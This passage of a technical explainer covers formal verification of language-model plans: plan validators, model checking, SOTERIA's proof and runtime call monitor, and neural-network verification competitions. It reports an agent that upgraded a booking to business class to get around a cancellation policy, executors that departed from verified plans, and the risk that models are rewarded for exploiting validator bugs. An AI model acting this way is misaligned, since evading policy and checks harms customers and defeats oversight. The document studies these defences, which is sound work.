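|---|---|---|
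| Abdulaziz and Lammich | The program accepts a plan exactly when it is valid, for actions without durations | The parser and the command-line interface |
| Abdulaziz and Koller | The same, for actions with durations | The parser |
| Wang and Abdulaziz | If the system reports "unsolvable", the problem has no plan | The parser, and the program that fills in the concrete objects |

All three also depend on Isabelle, on the definitions written in it, and on the tools that turn those definitions into a running program. Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues list more verified tools on their project page, including a planner that translates each planning problem into a formula in propositional logic.

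### How often language models produce valid plans

The best language models no longer fail at simple planning problems, as models did in studies from 2023 and 2024 that led several researchers to conclude that language models cannot plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The paper also tested the models with every name in the tasks replaced by a random string, to find out how much they relied on the meaning of words such as "truck".

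| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task and typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialized chips. Results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, but only 16 of 45 in a domain about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

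Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random names, so its training may have helped there. But it solved seven fewer tasks with random names in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't explain most of its success.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, almost a third. When a classical planner fails, it has usually run out of time or memory, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one. The tasks had no durations or numeric limits, so the results don't show how well these models would plan for a drone with a limited battery.

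Wording has a larger effect in some other tests. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the predicates in Blocksworld, a textbook domain about stacking blocks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% after all were renamed. The model attempted a plan every time, and the extra failures came from badly formed actions and unmet preconditions, both of which a validator detects. The test covered only Blocksworld, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in the study by Corrêa and colleagues fell much less, from 34 of 45 tasks to 31.

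### Can a language model check its own plan?

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested self-checking with a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model proposed a plan, a checker judged it, and the model tried again after each rejection, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how many of 100 problems each method solved in Blocksworld and in a version of it with obscured names.

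| Method | Blocksworld | Obscured names |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checker | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges its own plans | 55 | 0 |
| VAL, reporting only that the plan is wrong | 60 | 10 |
| VAL, reporting the first error | 87 | 8 |
| VAL, reporting every error | 83 | 6 |
| VAL, 15 fresh attempts without feedback | 68 | 9 |

GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones. When the names were obscured, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from having a sound validator choose among many guesses. Feedback still helped considerably in Blocksworld. Compared with a single attempt, fresh attempts solved 28 more problems, while reporting the first error to the model solved 47 more.

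Newer models are much better at checking plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used models from October 2024 and a more detailed prompt, which listed each action's preconditions and told the model to check the actions in order while keeping track of the state. In effect, the model carried out the validation algorithm in writing. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. On another Blocksworld set, a majority vote among five critiques brought Gemini close to the result it achieved with VAL as the checker. More recently, GPT-5 judged nearly all plans correctly in the test by Ramani and colleagues.

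An external validator is still useful even if language models are good judges of plans, mainly because engineers can inspect it, fix its bugs and, for some planning languages, prove that it is right about every plan. A language model's benchmark score gives no such assurance about longer plans or unfamiliar domains. However, a validator needs a formal model, and Bohnet and colleagues argue that most planning tasks of interest don't come with a perfect checker. For a holiday itinerary written in ordinary language, the language model's own critique may be the only automatic check available.

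When a formal model exists, engineers can run the language model and the validator in a loop that generates, checks and repairs plans. For the drone, the language model generates a round trip through all three sites, and the validator reports that step 7 leaves the battery at 14. The system then prompts the language model again with the failed plan and the error. This repeats until the validator accepts a plan or the system reaches a limit on attempts. The language model can't fix this plan by changing only step 7, because the drone has to turn back at B.

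If the validator is exact, an accepted plan is no less trustworthy for having taken many attempts. More attempts would make it less trustworthy under a statistical check, because such a check sometimes accepts bad plans by chance.

Researchers have also begun to use VAL in training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes using VAL's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) uses VAL to check plans during fine-tuning, and notes that the check works even if the model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it arrived at the plan. Bugs in the validator matter more in training, since a model could be rewarded for plans that exploit them.

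### What a "valid" verdict leaves out

A valid plan reaches the stated goal and follows the stated rules in the model, but it may still be bad. If the drone first flew to B and back five times, recharging after each trip, the plan would remain valid.

LexiCon's checker classifies plans as invalid, suboptimal or optimal by comparing the cost of each valid plan with the lowest possible cost. The checker needs that lowest cost beforehand, and confirming it requires a proof that no plan has a lower cost, which is as hard as the proofs of unsolvability above.

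The verdict also applies only to the exact actions that the validator checked. If a language model writes an action in the wrong format, LexiCon replaces it with the action whose spelling is most similar. This substitution is reasonable for scoring a benchmark, but on a real drone the executor might then carry out an action that the validator never checked.

A validator also can't detect harms that no rule mentions, such as flying low over a school.

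The battery readings are calculated from the action model, which may be wrong. In a second repair, the drone photographs A, returns to base to recharge, then photographs B and C and flies home. This plan is also valid and also uses 96 units in total, but its lowest reading is 36 instead of 46. If a headwind adds 17 units to the longer trip of each plan, the drone lands with 29 units under the first repair, but with 19 under the second, which breaks the rule.

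## Checking plans with branches and loops

The step-by-step calculation above works only for fixed lists of actions, and many generated plans are not fixed. The robot programs that Li and colleagues survey can read sensors and make choices while they run, so each reading can lead to a different sequence of actions. Some also contain their own feedback loops.

Suppose that only the corridor between B and base can close, and that the drone learns its status on reaching B. A language model proposes this plan:

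```
fly to A; photograph A; fly to B; photograph B
if the corridor from B to base is open:
    fly to base; recharge; fly to C; photograph C; fly to base
else:
    fly to C; photograph C; fly to base
```

With the corridor open, this is the repaired plan from the previous section, which is valid. The "else" branch avoids the closed corridor and still photographs C, but it completes the loop that the validator rejected there, and the drone lands with 14 units. An engineer who simulates the plan once, with the corridor open, will miss this problem.

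Two simulations would cover this plan. If each of the five corridors can be open or closed, there are 32 combinations. If the corridors can also change before each action, a plan with nine actions has 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible sequences of corridor states. A plan with a loop can have infinitely many runs.

*Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) calls a plan with branches and loops valid if every run ends and the goal is true at the end of each. In the paper's example, an agent has to get three components working. It knows that component 1 works exactly when components 2 and 3 both do, and that at least one of those two is broken. Component 1 must be broken, so the agent repairs it and then tests component 2. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, and the agent repairs it without a test. If component 2 is broken, the agent repairs it, tests component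 3, and repairs that too if it is broken. A proof that the plan is valid has to cover all three possible runs, which have three, four and five actions.

### Model checking

A model checker can cover all the runs of a plan without simulating them one at a time:

1. Turn the plan into an automaton, a diagram of the points in the plan and the steps between them.
2. Describe the environment as a transition system.
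3. Combine the two. Each combined state pairs a point in the plan with a state of the environment, and a transition exists wherever the plan and the environment can both take that step.
4. Begin with every permitted starting state and visit each state that the combined system can reach, keeping a record so as not to visit any state twice.
5. If a state breaks the rule, return the path that led to it. If no unvisited states are left, the rule is true of every run.

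The path in step 5 is a *counterexample*, which for the drone is the run with the corridor closed. An ordinary plan validator can confirm it, and the language model can use it to repair the plan. One repair is to fly home from B through A when the direct corridor is closed. The drone then lands with 26 units, recharges and photographs C on a second trip.

Some rules, such as those with "until", depend on what happened earlier. For these, the model checker adds another small automaton that tracks how much of the rule the run has satisfied so far.

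The search is feasible because many runs pass through the same states. The nine-action plan faces 35 trillion sequences of corridor changes, but it has only ten points, counting the start and the end, with 32 corridor combinations at each, so the search visits at most 320 states. The number of states grows quickly when the plan allows more freedom. A drone that could take any action in the action model would have four positions, 101 battery levels, eight combinations of photos and 32 combinations of corridors, or 103,424 states. Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles that number. This growth, called *state-space explosion*, is the main limit on model checking.

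### Checking robot programs and joining them together

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), Yang, Ward and colleagues applied model checking to robot programs written by GPT-4o-mini. The programs call sensing functions, which return true or false, and action functions, which make the robot act. Their software parses a program into a syntax tree, which shows how its statements are nested, and then uses a fixed set of rules to convert the tree into an automaton. It can't convert a program that uses a construct the rules don't cover.

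Their model of the environment has one state for each combination of sensor readings and lets any combination follow any other, so if a program passes, no sequence of readings can make it break the rule. However, the check may reject a program because of a sequence that would never happen in practice.

In one task, a robot had to turn right at an intersection without sending a driving command at the step after it saw a pedestrian. GPT-4o-mini wrote one program that stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker found a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrived after the stop. Another program for the same task passed. In a second task, the robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and could ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were in the room. The model checker found a counterexample that few engineers would think to simulate,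 in which a person took the backpack and answered "no", and the robot then asked the next person without checking that the backpack was still there.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 programs that had passed the check. The share of new driving programs that met the rules rose to nearly 100%, although a single worked example in the prompt did about as well.

Long missions often consist of several shorter plans, and checking each one takes much less work than checking the whole sequence. According to a theorem in the paper, a sequence of plans satisfies a safety rule if each plan satisfies it on its own and no transition from one plan to the next violates it.

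This reasoning also needs the second plan to be safe from wherever the first one ends. That is automatic in the paper's robot examples, because the researchers check every program from every combination of sensor readings, but not when safety depends on battery charge. For example, the plan "fly from B to C, photograph C, fly to base" is safe with a full battery and finishes with 53 units. If the drone has already photographed A and B, it starts the same plan with 61 units and finishes with 14.

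Another problem is that the theorem is stated for every safety property, but its second assumption concerns only the step where the plans meet. That is enough for the pedestrian rule, which compares neighbouring steps, but not for a rule such as "the drone recharges at most once per mission". If two plans each include one recharge and the step between them includes none, both plans keep the rule and the theorem's assumptions hold, but the combined mission breaks the rule by including two recharges. To join plans safely under a rule like this, an engineer has to carry the relevant history, here the number of recharges so far, from each plan to the next.

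### Deductive verification

*Deductive verification* replaces the visit to each state with a formula that describes many states at once. The verifier carries the formula through the plan:

1. Write a formula for the permitted starting states.
2. At a branch, add the condition to the formula on the "if" side and its opposite on the "else" side.
3. Before each action, prove that the formula implies the action's precondition.
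4. Update the formula with the action's effects.
5. Where two branches meet again, join their formulas with "or".
6. At the end, prove that the formula implies the goal.

Step 3 requires a proof of Σ ∧ *g* → *P*, where Σ is the formula for the current states, *g* is the branch condition and *P* is the precondition. An automated theorem prover usually searches for this proof.

Suppose the drone may take off with any charge *b* from 90 to 100, and each flight has the precondition that it leaves at least 20 units. After the photo of B, the battery level is *b* − 39, whatever *b* was. There are three possible ways home:

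| Route from B | Battery on landing | Needed at take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | *b* − 54 | 74 |
| Through C, with a photo | *b* − 86 | 106 |
| Through A | *b* − 74 | 94 |

The direct route is safe for every permitted charge. The route through C is never safe, since it would need a take-off charge above the battery's capacity of 100 units. The route through A, the repair suggested above, is safe from a full battery, but the proof still fails because a drone that took off with 90 units would land with only 16. Requiring at least 94 units at take-off, the minimum given by the formula, would fix this.

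A model checker could find the same error by trying all 11 whole-number charges. Deductive verification is most useful when a value has no fixed range, such as a refund amount or a reservation number, because a model checker can't try every possibility. Once part of the plan has been verified, deductive verification can also treat that part as a single action with its own precondition and effects.

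Model checking has the advantage of being automatic once it has a finite model, and if the plan can break a rule, it returns a specific run that does so. A failed proof attempt is less informative because the plan may be wrong, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

### Loops, arithmetic and size

A model checker can handle a loop if the combined system has finitely many states, because the search eventually finds only states it has already visited. A counter with no upper limit makes the number of states infinite. An engineer can then limit the search to, say, the first 50 steps, which may find errors but can't prove that there are none later.

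Deductive verification has a different difficulty. Following a loop pass by pass might never end, so the engineer needs an invariant that every pass preserves. Take this plan, with every corridor open:

```
while some site has no photo:
    fly to that site; photograph it; fly to base; recharge
```

A suitable invariant is "at the start of each pass, the drone is at base with 100 units". A round trip with a photo uses 32 units for A or B and 42 for C, so the battery never falls below 58. The same proof would work for a thousand sites, provided each round trip used at most 80 units. The proof that the loop ends uses the number of sites without a photo, which falls by one on each pass. If photos can fail and the drone tries again, that number may stay the same, and the drone could fly back and forth forever without breaking the battery rule.

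No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop, or decide whether every loop ends. Even when verification is decidable, it can be very hard. Lang and Zanuttini study plans that branch on what the agent knows. Verifying such plans when they contain loops is *EXPSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with exponentially growing memory. They describe short plans whose only run has 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps, where *n* roughly measures the size of the plan. For *n* = 6, that is about 18 billion billion steps.

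Arithmetic also limits what a prover can check. Algorithms can decide whether any formula that only adds and compares whole numbers is true. No algorithm can do this for every formula that also multiplies unknown whole numbers together, as when battery use is distance times a wind factor and neither is known. In practice, engineers give the prover a time limit and treat an inconclusive result as a failure.

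Dantas and colleagues report that verified systems for language-model agents handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions, and that none of the studies they reviewed used model checking on realistic software-engineering tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions. One tool they cite, AgentProof, checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. However, it requires a finite graph that is available in advance, and most deployed agents choose their next steps as they go.

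### A plan for cancelling a flight

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is a system that uses deductive verification on plans for software agents. It combines a proof about the plan with a separate check on every tool call. Each tool has a contract, like the refund tool's above, and policy rules govern the order of calls and the data passed between them. A language model drafts the contracts and rules, and a person corrects them.

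The planner, also a language model, writes each plan as a *guarded transition system*. This is a diagram of states joined by transitions, each of which makes at most one tool call. A *guard* is a condition that must be true before the plan can take a transition. One plan in the paper handles a request to cancel an airline reservation. In simplified form:

```
LOOK UP:    resv  = get_reservation(id)          then CHECK AGE
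CHECK AGE:  hours = hours_since_booking(resv)    then DECIDE
DECIDE:     if hours <= 24 then CANCEL, otherwise REFUSE
CANCEL:     cancel_reservation(id)               then DONE
```

The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the plan checks this. The airline also requires the agent to confirm first that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, but the plan omits this step. The cancellation would still go through, because the cancellation tool doesn't enforce the policy.

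SOTERIA turns the plan into proof conditions for Dafny, a program verifier that relies on an automated theorem prover. The conditions cover three matters:

- **Tool contracts.** The formula at each state must imply the precondition of the next call. At CANCEL, for instance, the formula includes the postconditions of the two earlier calls and the fact that `hours` is at most 24.
- **Progress.** Some run must be able to reach every state, and at least one guard must always be true. The guards at DECIDE cover every possible value. If the plan refused only after 48 hours, a 30-hour-old booking would leave it stuck.
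- **Policy.** Every complete run must satisfy every rule.

The flown-status rule is about past calls, which the plan's own variables don't record. SOTERIA therefore adds a *ghost state*, a set of extra variables that exist only in the proof. They include a step counter, a log of calls to each tool that a rule mentions, and a record of which tool results contributed to each variable. In terms of the logs, the rule becomes:

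> For every cancellation *i*, there is a flown-status check *j* such that step(*j*) < step(*i*), *j* and *i* concern the same reservation, and *j* returned "not flown".

On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-status log is empty, so the proof fails. SOTERIA rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool and reports the failed rule to the planner. The rule requires a flown-status check showing that the customer has not flown, so the corrected plan has to add the missing call, branch on its result, and refuse the cancellation if the customer has flown.

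The planner can retry up to eight times. If every attempt fails, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified plan and warns the executor about the rules it could not prove.

SOTERIA also keeps a library of *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each sub-plan has a contract, and the proof of a larger plan relies on that contract instead of the sub-plan's internal steps. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed the proof within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans. The drawback, as with the drone's recharges, is that when a rule connects calls inside two different sub-plans, the proof can use only the information in their contracts.

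The proof also assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. The prover gets ten seconds per state and may not finish in that time. SOTERIA rejects any plan whose transitions form a loop, so it would reject the drone's "while" plan above.

### Checking every call as well

In SOTERIA, the executor is a language model that can depart from the verified plan. It receives the remaining steps as a flowchart, updated as results arrive, but it can call any tool. Before each call runs, a component called SpecMonitor adds it to the history so far and checks the extended history against the rules. If the call would break a rule, SpecMonitor blocks it and gives the executor the reason, and the executor can use the flowchart to find another way forward. The check takes very little time because the history contains actual values, so no theorem proving is needed.

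After an allowed call, SpecMonitor tests the tool's postcondition. If the postcondition is false, SpecMonitor stops the whole execution, because the proof depended on it. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. SpecMonitor tests these rules at the end of the task.

There is also a strict mode, in which the executor may take only the transitions in a fully verified plan. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. In strict mode, the system blocks the harmless lookup because it isn't in the plan, while in the more flexible mode, SpecMonitor allows it because it breaks no rule.

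### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 tasks involving files, documents and the command line from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-using jobs. Each of four language models attempted every task once. The researchers compared SOTERIA with using no guardrail, with NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call, and with AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check calls against formal rules.

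The table gives percentages of tasks. The column for the best alternative counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule. SOTERIA broke none.

| Benchmark | Model | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, best alternative | Completed, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
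| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
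| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

*Conformance*, the share of tasks with no violation, was 100% for SOTERIA throughout and between 41.9% and 93.0% for the alternatives.

The largest gain, for Opus on retail tasks, seems to come mostly from having a plan at all. Without one, Opus often gathered all the necessary information and then handed the customer to a human, and it made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With SOTERIA's plan, it made the change in all of those tasks.

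On Toolathlon, Haiku and Opus both completed more tasks without a guardrail than with SOTERIA. Haiku completed seven of 43 without it and four with it, while Opus completed 13 without it and eight with it. SOTERIA scores higher only if tasks with violations count as failures, which lowers the unguarded scores to two and five. Whether they should count depends on the rule. Some Toolathlon rules prevent serious damage, such as deleting database tables. Others are closer to good habits, such as listing a folder before writing a file, and an agent can break them and still write the correct file.

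Most of these figures come from single attempts. The researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. SOTERIA completed 50.8% of tasks on average and AgentSpec completed 48.0% without a violation, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference in conformance was clearer, at 100% for SOTERIA and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

On airline and retail tasks, SOTERIA cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as the same model without a guardrail, because it writes a new plan after every customer message. With Opus, for example, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and SOTERIA was cheaper on them for all four models.

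### The proof or the check?

The researchers also built the system up one part at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With a check on each call | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

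Verifying the plans removed only three violations for each model. Unproved rules explain some of the remaining violations, but probably not most of them. With sub-plans, about 95% of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, but its executor still broke rules 12 times. The executor most likely departed from correct plans.

Checking each call removed every remaining violation. It also raised the success rate, because a blocked agent could often find a permitted route. In other studies, however, agents have failed tasks after being blocked. The experiment didn't test the check without verified plans, so it doesn't show how much the proofs add to the check.

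SpecMonitor blocks calls that would break the formal rules, and the evaluation counts violations of those same rules, so a score near zero is expected. The score of zero violations shows that the software works as intended, but it can't show that the rules express the airline's policy. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company applying the system to a new policy would not have that advantage at the start.

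One of the paper's examples shows how a policy violation could pass the formal check. A customer asked for two cancellations, and GPT-5.4-mini, without a guardrail, upgraded one reservation to business class before cancelling it, because business-class bookings qualify for cancellation. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround the policy does not permit. The formal rule, as printed, requires only an earlier lookup that shows a business-class booking or another valid ground for cancellation. The agent broke this rule because all its lookups came before the upgrade. If it had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirmed that the customer had not flown, the cancellation would have satisfied the rules.

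## Why a correct plan does not prove correct behaviour

An engineer who wants more than a proof about one plan can try to prove something about the planner, so that the guarantee also covers plans it has not yet produced. Another approach is to close the gap between the model and the real flight, so that the guarantee covers what the drone does. Researchers have made progress on both, but neither has yet led to a guarantee for a language-model planner that acts in the physical world.

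### Check each plan, or prove the planner correct?

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into a faulty one. For decades, compiler writers have had to choose between proving the compiler correct and checking each translation. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation. After every compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the machine code does what the source program specifies. Plan validation similarly checks each plan against the task it is meant to accomplish.

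The alternative is to prove the compiler correct, as Xavier Leroy and his colleagues did for CompCert, a compiler for the C language. They proved that if CompCert produces machine code for any source program with a well-defined meaning, the code behaves as the program allows. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), a University of Utah team later tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs. Every compiler translated some programs wrongly, but the errors they found in CompCert came from parts that the proof did not cover.

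CompCert also uses translation validation internally. To decide which values to keep in the processor's fast registers, it runs an unverified search program and then tests the answer with a verified checker. A language model paired with a verified plan validator has the same structure.

A language model is a poor candidate for a proof like CompCert's. That proof follows the compiler's design pass by pass, and a trained network has no comparable passes. Retraining also changes the weights, so a proof about the old weights would no longer apply.

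Checking each output avoids these problems, but it doesn't replace the bad plans it rejects. A validator would have caught all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures in the competition test described earlier, but almost a third of the tasks would still have had no plan. A missing plan does no harm while the drone is on the ground. But if a corridor closes during flight and the drone needs a new route within seconds, rejecting the plan leaves it without one.

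### Proving a bound on a network's outputs

Engineers can still prove narrower claims about a neural network. A network is a mathematical function, so a verifier can analyze it even if nobody can interpret what it has learned. The engineer chooses a region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photo by at most a tiny amount per pixel, and a condition on the output, such as "the label is still *stop sign*". The verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region. There are far too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier computes bounds on the output over the whole region.

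Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Here is a tiny network with one input and two ReLUs:

*y* = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1), for *x* from 0 to 2

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, calculates the lowest and highest value of each part separately:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
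|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 2 |
| relu(*x*) | 0 | 2 |
| *x* − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| relu(*x* − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| *y* | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The true range of *y* is 0 to 1. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, *y* rises with it and then stays at 1. The interval from −1 to 2 is correct but too wide, because the method bounds each ReLU separately and doesn't use the fact that both receive the same *x*. For *y* to reach 2, *x* would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second. The verifier therefore can't prove that *y* stays below 1.5, even though *y* never exceeds 1.

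A better method keeps each bound as a formula in *x*. Over this range, relu(*x*) is simply *x*. The other term, relu(*x* − 1), is never below the line *x* − 1 and never above the line *x*/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Substituting these lines gives

*y* ≥ *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2 ≥ 0

*y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1

These bounds match the true range exactly, so the condition is proved. The choice of line matters, because a verifier that used the equally valid bound relu(*x* − 1) ≥ 0 instead would get only *y* ≤ *x*, which allows values up to 2. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good lines automatically.

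In larger networks, even the best lines are often too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. In the example, it could treat *x* below 1 and *x* above 1 separately. Within each case, every ReLU is either off or passes its input through unchanged, which leaves a linear formula. With *n* undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases. Good bounds rule out most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

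### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Researchers compare these tools every year at VNN-COMP. Each test instance consists of a network, an input region, a condition on the output and a time limit. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%), proving the condition in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

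That percentage depends as much on the choice of problems as on the tools. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which to include in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that its author entered as a baseline, settled 1,551 instances, almost half. However, some benchmark designers removed easy cases in advance.

The networks vary widely in size:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
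|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies images, using transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies images | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 instances let only a single pixel change, which leaves the verifier little to explore. Architecture matters more. Language models are transformers, and the ViT benchmark contains only small transformers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that full-sized versions are so hard to verify that the designers cut them to two or three layers with three attention heads each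 and replaced one standard component. The resulting classifiers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses state-of-the-art networks trained this way. Its standard-width network for small photographs, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that no such change would cause a wrong label. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

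The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong, which includes claiming a counterexample without providing a valid one. The winner had one wrong answer and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Vibecheck, which finished second, had none. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

When two tools disagree, the organizers accept a claimed violation only if the tool making the claim produces a working counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to supply proofs that another program can check, like the certificates for unsolvable planning problems described earlier. They also note that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a computer running the network rounds at every step, so a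 result very close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network.

### Controllers in a loop

VNN-COMP tests a network on one input at a time. When a network steers a vehicle, its commands change the vehicle's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. To verify this loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states, computes all the commands the network could give, and then computes every state the vehicle could reach before the next command. It repeats this until the end of the time period. Each calculation slightly overestimates the true set and builds on the previous overestimate, so the computed set can become too large to be useful.

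*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of four tools on 12 problems of this type. Each controller has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In the problem closest to the drone mission, a small network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons must bring a quadrotor to a set altitude and keep it there, all within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, after dividing the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting region one-hundredth as wide in each direction, and immrax has no result for this problem.

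In one unsolved spacecraft-docking problem, the spacecraft must spend 40 seconds below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. The controller looks stable in simulation, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows uncontrollably.

Some verification results depend on how the tool models the control loop. In one problem, a neural network balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the network meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and its analysis showed that the same network fails. Both results can be correct because the tools analysed different systems.

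In another problem, a pilot follows climb and descent advice from a set of networks but has some choice of acceleration. For one initial rate of descent, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoids a near collision if the pilot always picks the middle option, and found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst. The two cases differ only in the assumption about how the pilot carries out the advice.

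### Why language-model planners are out of reach

The size of language models is the most obvious obstacle. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has about 58 times as many parameters as the largest network in VNN-COMP. Transformers also multiply input-dependent quantities by each other, and straight-line bounds fit these products poorly.

Plans are also long. A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, which makes another closed loop. If the bounds allow two tokens at some point, the verifier has to follow both continuations, and 200 such points would give 2²⁰⁰ possible texts. Most systems also choose tokens partly at random.

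Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer would have to decide what to prove. For an image, slightly different photos of the same sign form a reasonable input region. Requests are harder to group, because "photograph A and C" and "photograph A, not C" are almost the same text but call for different plans. The output condition is also difficult to write. Whether a plan is valid depends on an action model, so the condition would have to contain a whole plan validator. It would be easier to require that small changes in wording never change the plan, but a model that always returned the same invalid plan would satisfy this condition.

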